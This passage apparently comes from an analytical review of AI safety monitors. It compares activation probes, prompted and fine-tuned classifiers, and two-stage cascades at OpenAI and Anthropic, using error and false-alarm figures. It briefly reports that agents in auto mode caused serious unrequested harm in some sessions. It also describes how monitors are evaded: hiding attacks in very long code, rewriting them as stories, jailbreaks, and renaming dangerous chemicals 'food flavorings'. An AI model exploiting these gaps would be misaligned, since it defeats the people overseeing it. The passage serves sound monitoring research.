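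Training did not consistently beat prompting. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B ranked conversations better than the probes did, but a fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B ranked them worse. The best prompted model, Llama 3.3 70B, also did better than the probes. The main probe scored 0.916, where 1 is perfect, while the paper gives the 70B model's score as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another. Probes overtook the prompted 70B model when given labeled examples from the test datasets. The researchers did not give the fine-tuned language models these examples, which might have improved them as well.

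The probe is far cheaper, at about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 140 billion for a separate 70-billion-parameter model.

Both approaches were sensitive to wording. The probe classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an "emergency exit" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". The prompted models' scores varied across four prompt templates, especially for small models. The probes were also poorly calibrated, usually underestimating the stakes, and so were most of the language models.

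### Cyberattack requests and very long inputs

Kramár and colleagues tested monitors on requests for help with cyberattacks, which can look much like ordinary security work. They compared prompted Gemini 2.5 models with probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and trained the probes on about 3,200 mostly short examples. The false-alarm columns cover short coding prompts and short, harmless security questions. The last column covers attack requests that a model had rewritten as stories.

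| Monitor | False alarms, coding | False alarms, security | Misses, short attacks | Misses, long attacks | Misses, known jailbreaks | Misses, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 10.6% | 33.9% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% |
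| Rolling-window probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Averaging probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest overall error, 2.04%, compared with 2.64% for the rolling-window probe. According to the paper's text, another probe beat all the language models, but the paper's results table lists that probe's error as 2.50%. Overall error weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses, so an operator with other priorities might rank the monitors differently. The more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro raised fewer false alarms than Flash but missed more attacks of every kind.

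Long inputs separated the designs most clearly. The researchers hid attack requests among computer code, in prompts that could approach a million tokens. The averaging probe missed nearly all of them. Suppose that 20 tokens of an attack score +10 each and the other 999,980 tokens score −1. The average is −0.9998, almost the same as for harmless code. The rolling-window probe looks at ten neighboring tokens at a time and keeps the highest result:

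score = max over all windows of ( Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ )

Here vⱼ is the harm score of token j, and αⱼ is that token's learned weight. In the example, a window inside the attack scores +10 no matter how long the rest of the prompt is.

Taking the highest score raises the risk of false alarms on long harmless texts, because they contain more passages that might look suspicious. A probe that picked out individual tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The rolling-window probe flagged 1.2% of those harmless prompts, and prompted Flash flagged 0.7%.

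An attention probe trained on long inputs also worked, missing only 1.3% of long attacks, but its training cost 22 times as much. Prompted models needed no such training, but Flash Lite missed more than half of the long attacks. An operator who chooses a small prompted monitor to save money should therefore test it on prompts as long as those it will receive.

### Why probes and prompted models work well together

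Kramár and colleagues got their best results by combining a probe with prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system passes a prompt if the probe's score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and uses Flash's classification otherwise. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash produced a lower error than using either monitor alone. A combination with a fiftieth of Flash's running cost also had a lower error than Flash alone. The error bars are wide, however, so the savings are more certain than the gain in accuracy.

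Passing more cases to the language model eventually made the results worse. This would make sense if the probe is very reliable at extreme scores, because the language model would then overturn more correct verdicts than wrong ones. The two also have different weaknesses. Flash missed 8.7% of known jailbreaks and the probe only 2.4%, but the probe missed twice as many attacks disguised as stories.

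McKenzie and colleagues found a similar benefit on high-stakes conversations. They sent the cases with middling probe scores to a language model and averaged the two scores. With a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, sending 40% of conversations worked as well as running that model on all of them. Pairing the probe with some weaker models also improved its results, but adding a prompted 1-billion-parameter Gemma made them much worse. Pairing did not beat the prompted 70B model at its best.

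*Constitutional Classifiers++* provides more direct evidence that probes and text classifiers make different errors. On attempted jailbreaks, the scores of a probe and a fine-tuned text classifier correlated less than those of two text classifiers, even though all three were trained on similar data. Panels of general-purpose models gain little from voting because they share so many mistakes. Pairing a monitor that reads text with one that reads activations therefore seems a better way to get independent assessments than adding another model that reads the same text.

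Auto mode lacks this advantage because both of its stages use the same model and nearly the same prompt. The second stage makes the verdicts more careful, but it probably misses many of the same problems as the first.

### Two-stage systems at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI uses small classifiers to select content for Safety Reasoner, and their task can be simple. For biological risks, the first classifier only decides whether the content is about biology, which is easier than judging whether it is dangerous. Safety Reasoner sometimes runs in the background while the user receives the answer. This avoids a delay, but the user may read something harmful before OpenAI can intervene.

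*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports Anthropic's latest published results for its constitutional classifiers, which screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Older versions judged requests and answers separately, and attackers got around them by having the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The newer versions judge each answer together with the request.

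In the final system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks every exchange as the model writes. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines their log-odds:

combined score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Both monitors therefore contribute to the verdict on an escalated exchange, whereas in auto mode the second stage's verdict replaces the first's. Anthropic ran the two-monitor system on a month of real traffic from December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that read everything.

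False alarms affected at most 0.05% of traffic, since they are a subset of all flags. Anthropic contrasts this rate with the 0.38% that its first system refused. The improvement looks smaller in the paper's comparison of four systems, where the previous generation refused 0.073% and a two-stage version without probes refused 0.036%.

The paper also measures robustness by counting serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Hired attackers found one in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the previous generation. At the old rate, they would have found between three and four, so the lower count could be luck. No attack obtained detailed answers to all eight questions.

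These results show that a trained system can run with little compute and very few refusals. A prompted monitor might do the same, but Anthropic did not test one on the same traffic. Auto mode's 0.4% false-alarm rate is not a fair comparison because auto mode judges a much wider range of actions.

### What flagged cases leave out

Neither the 0.05% refusal rate nor any other count of flags measures how much harm a monitor misses. Companies usually review what their monitors flag, which by definition excludes the harm the monitors miss.

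Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval in real use has a version of this problem. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But these are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how many sessions of each kind there were. The hypothetical numbers below would produce the same percentages.

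| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 63 | 96 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Auto mode has the lower percentage here but 50% more harmful sessions. Users also choose their mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so manual sessions may have involved riskier work.

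Counting blocks is no better a test of whether a monitor works. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a block, and calls this evidence that the monitor is useful. False alarms alone could explain that figure, because with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one block (1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 0.10).

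One way to estimate misses is to compare what two reviewers find. If they work independently, the total number of harmful items is roughly

total ≈ found by A × found by B / found by both

We can check this method against the experiment with paid testers, where the true total was 1,053. The formula gives 143 × 937 / 137 = 978. Together the testers and auto mode found 943 commands, so the estimate implies that 35 were missed by both, but the real number was 110. The estimate was too low because the two did not find commands independently. Auto mode was slightly more likely to catch the commands that testers noticed.

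A random sample of passed items avoids this problem, but it has to be large. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 exchanges that the constitutional classifiers had passed and found nothing harmful. The share of harmful exchanges among those passed could still be as high as 0.1%, twice the share that the system flags. In that case, the system would be missing at least two thirds of the harmful exchanges. Reviewers could find misses faster by concentrating on exchanges that the probe had escalated and the system then allowed, but they would not find the harmful exchanges that the probe itself had passed.
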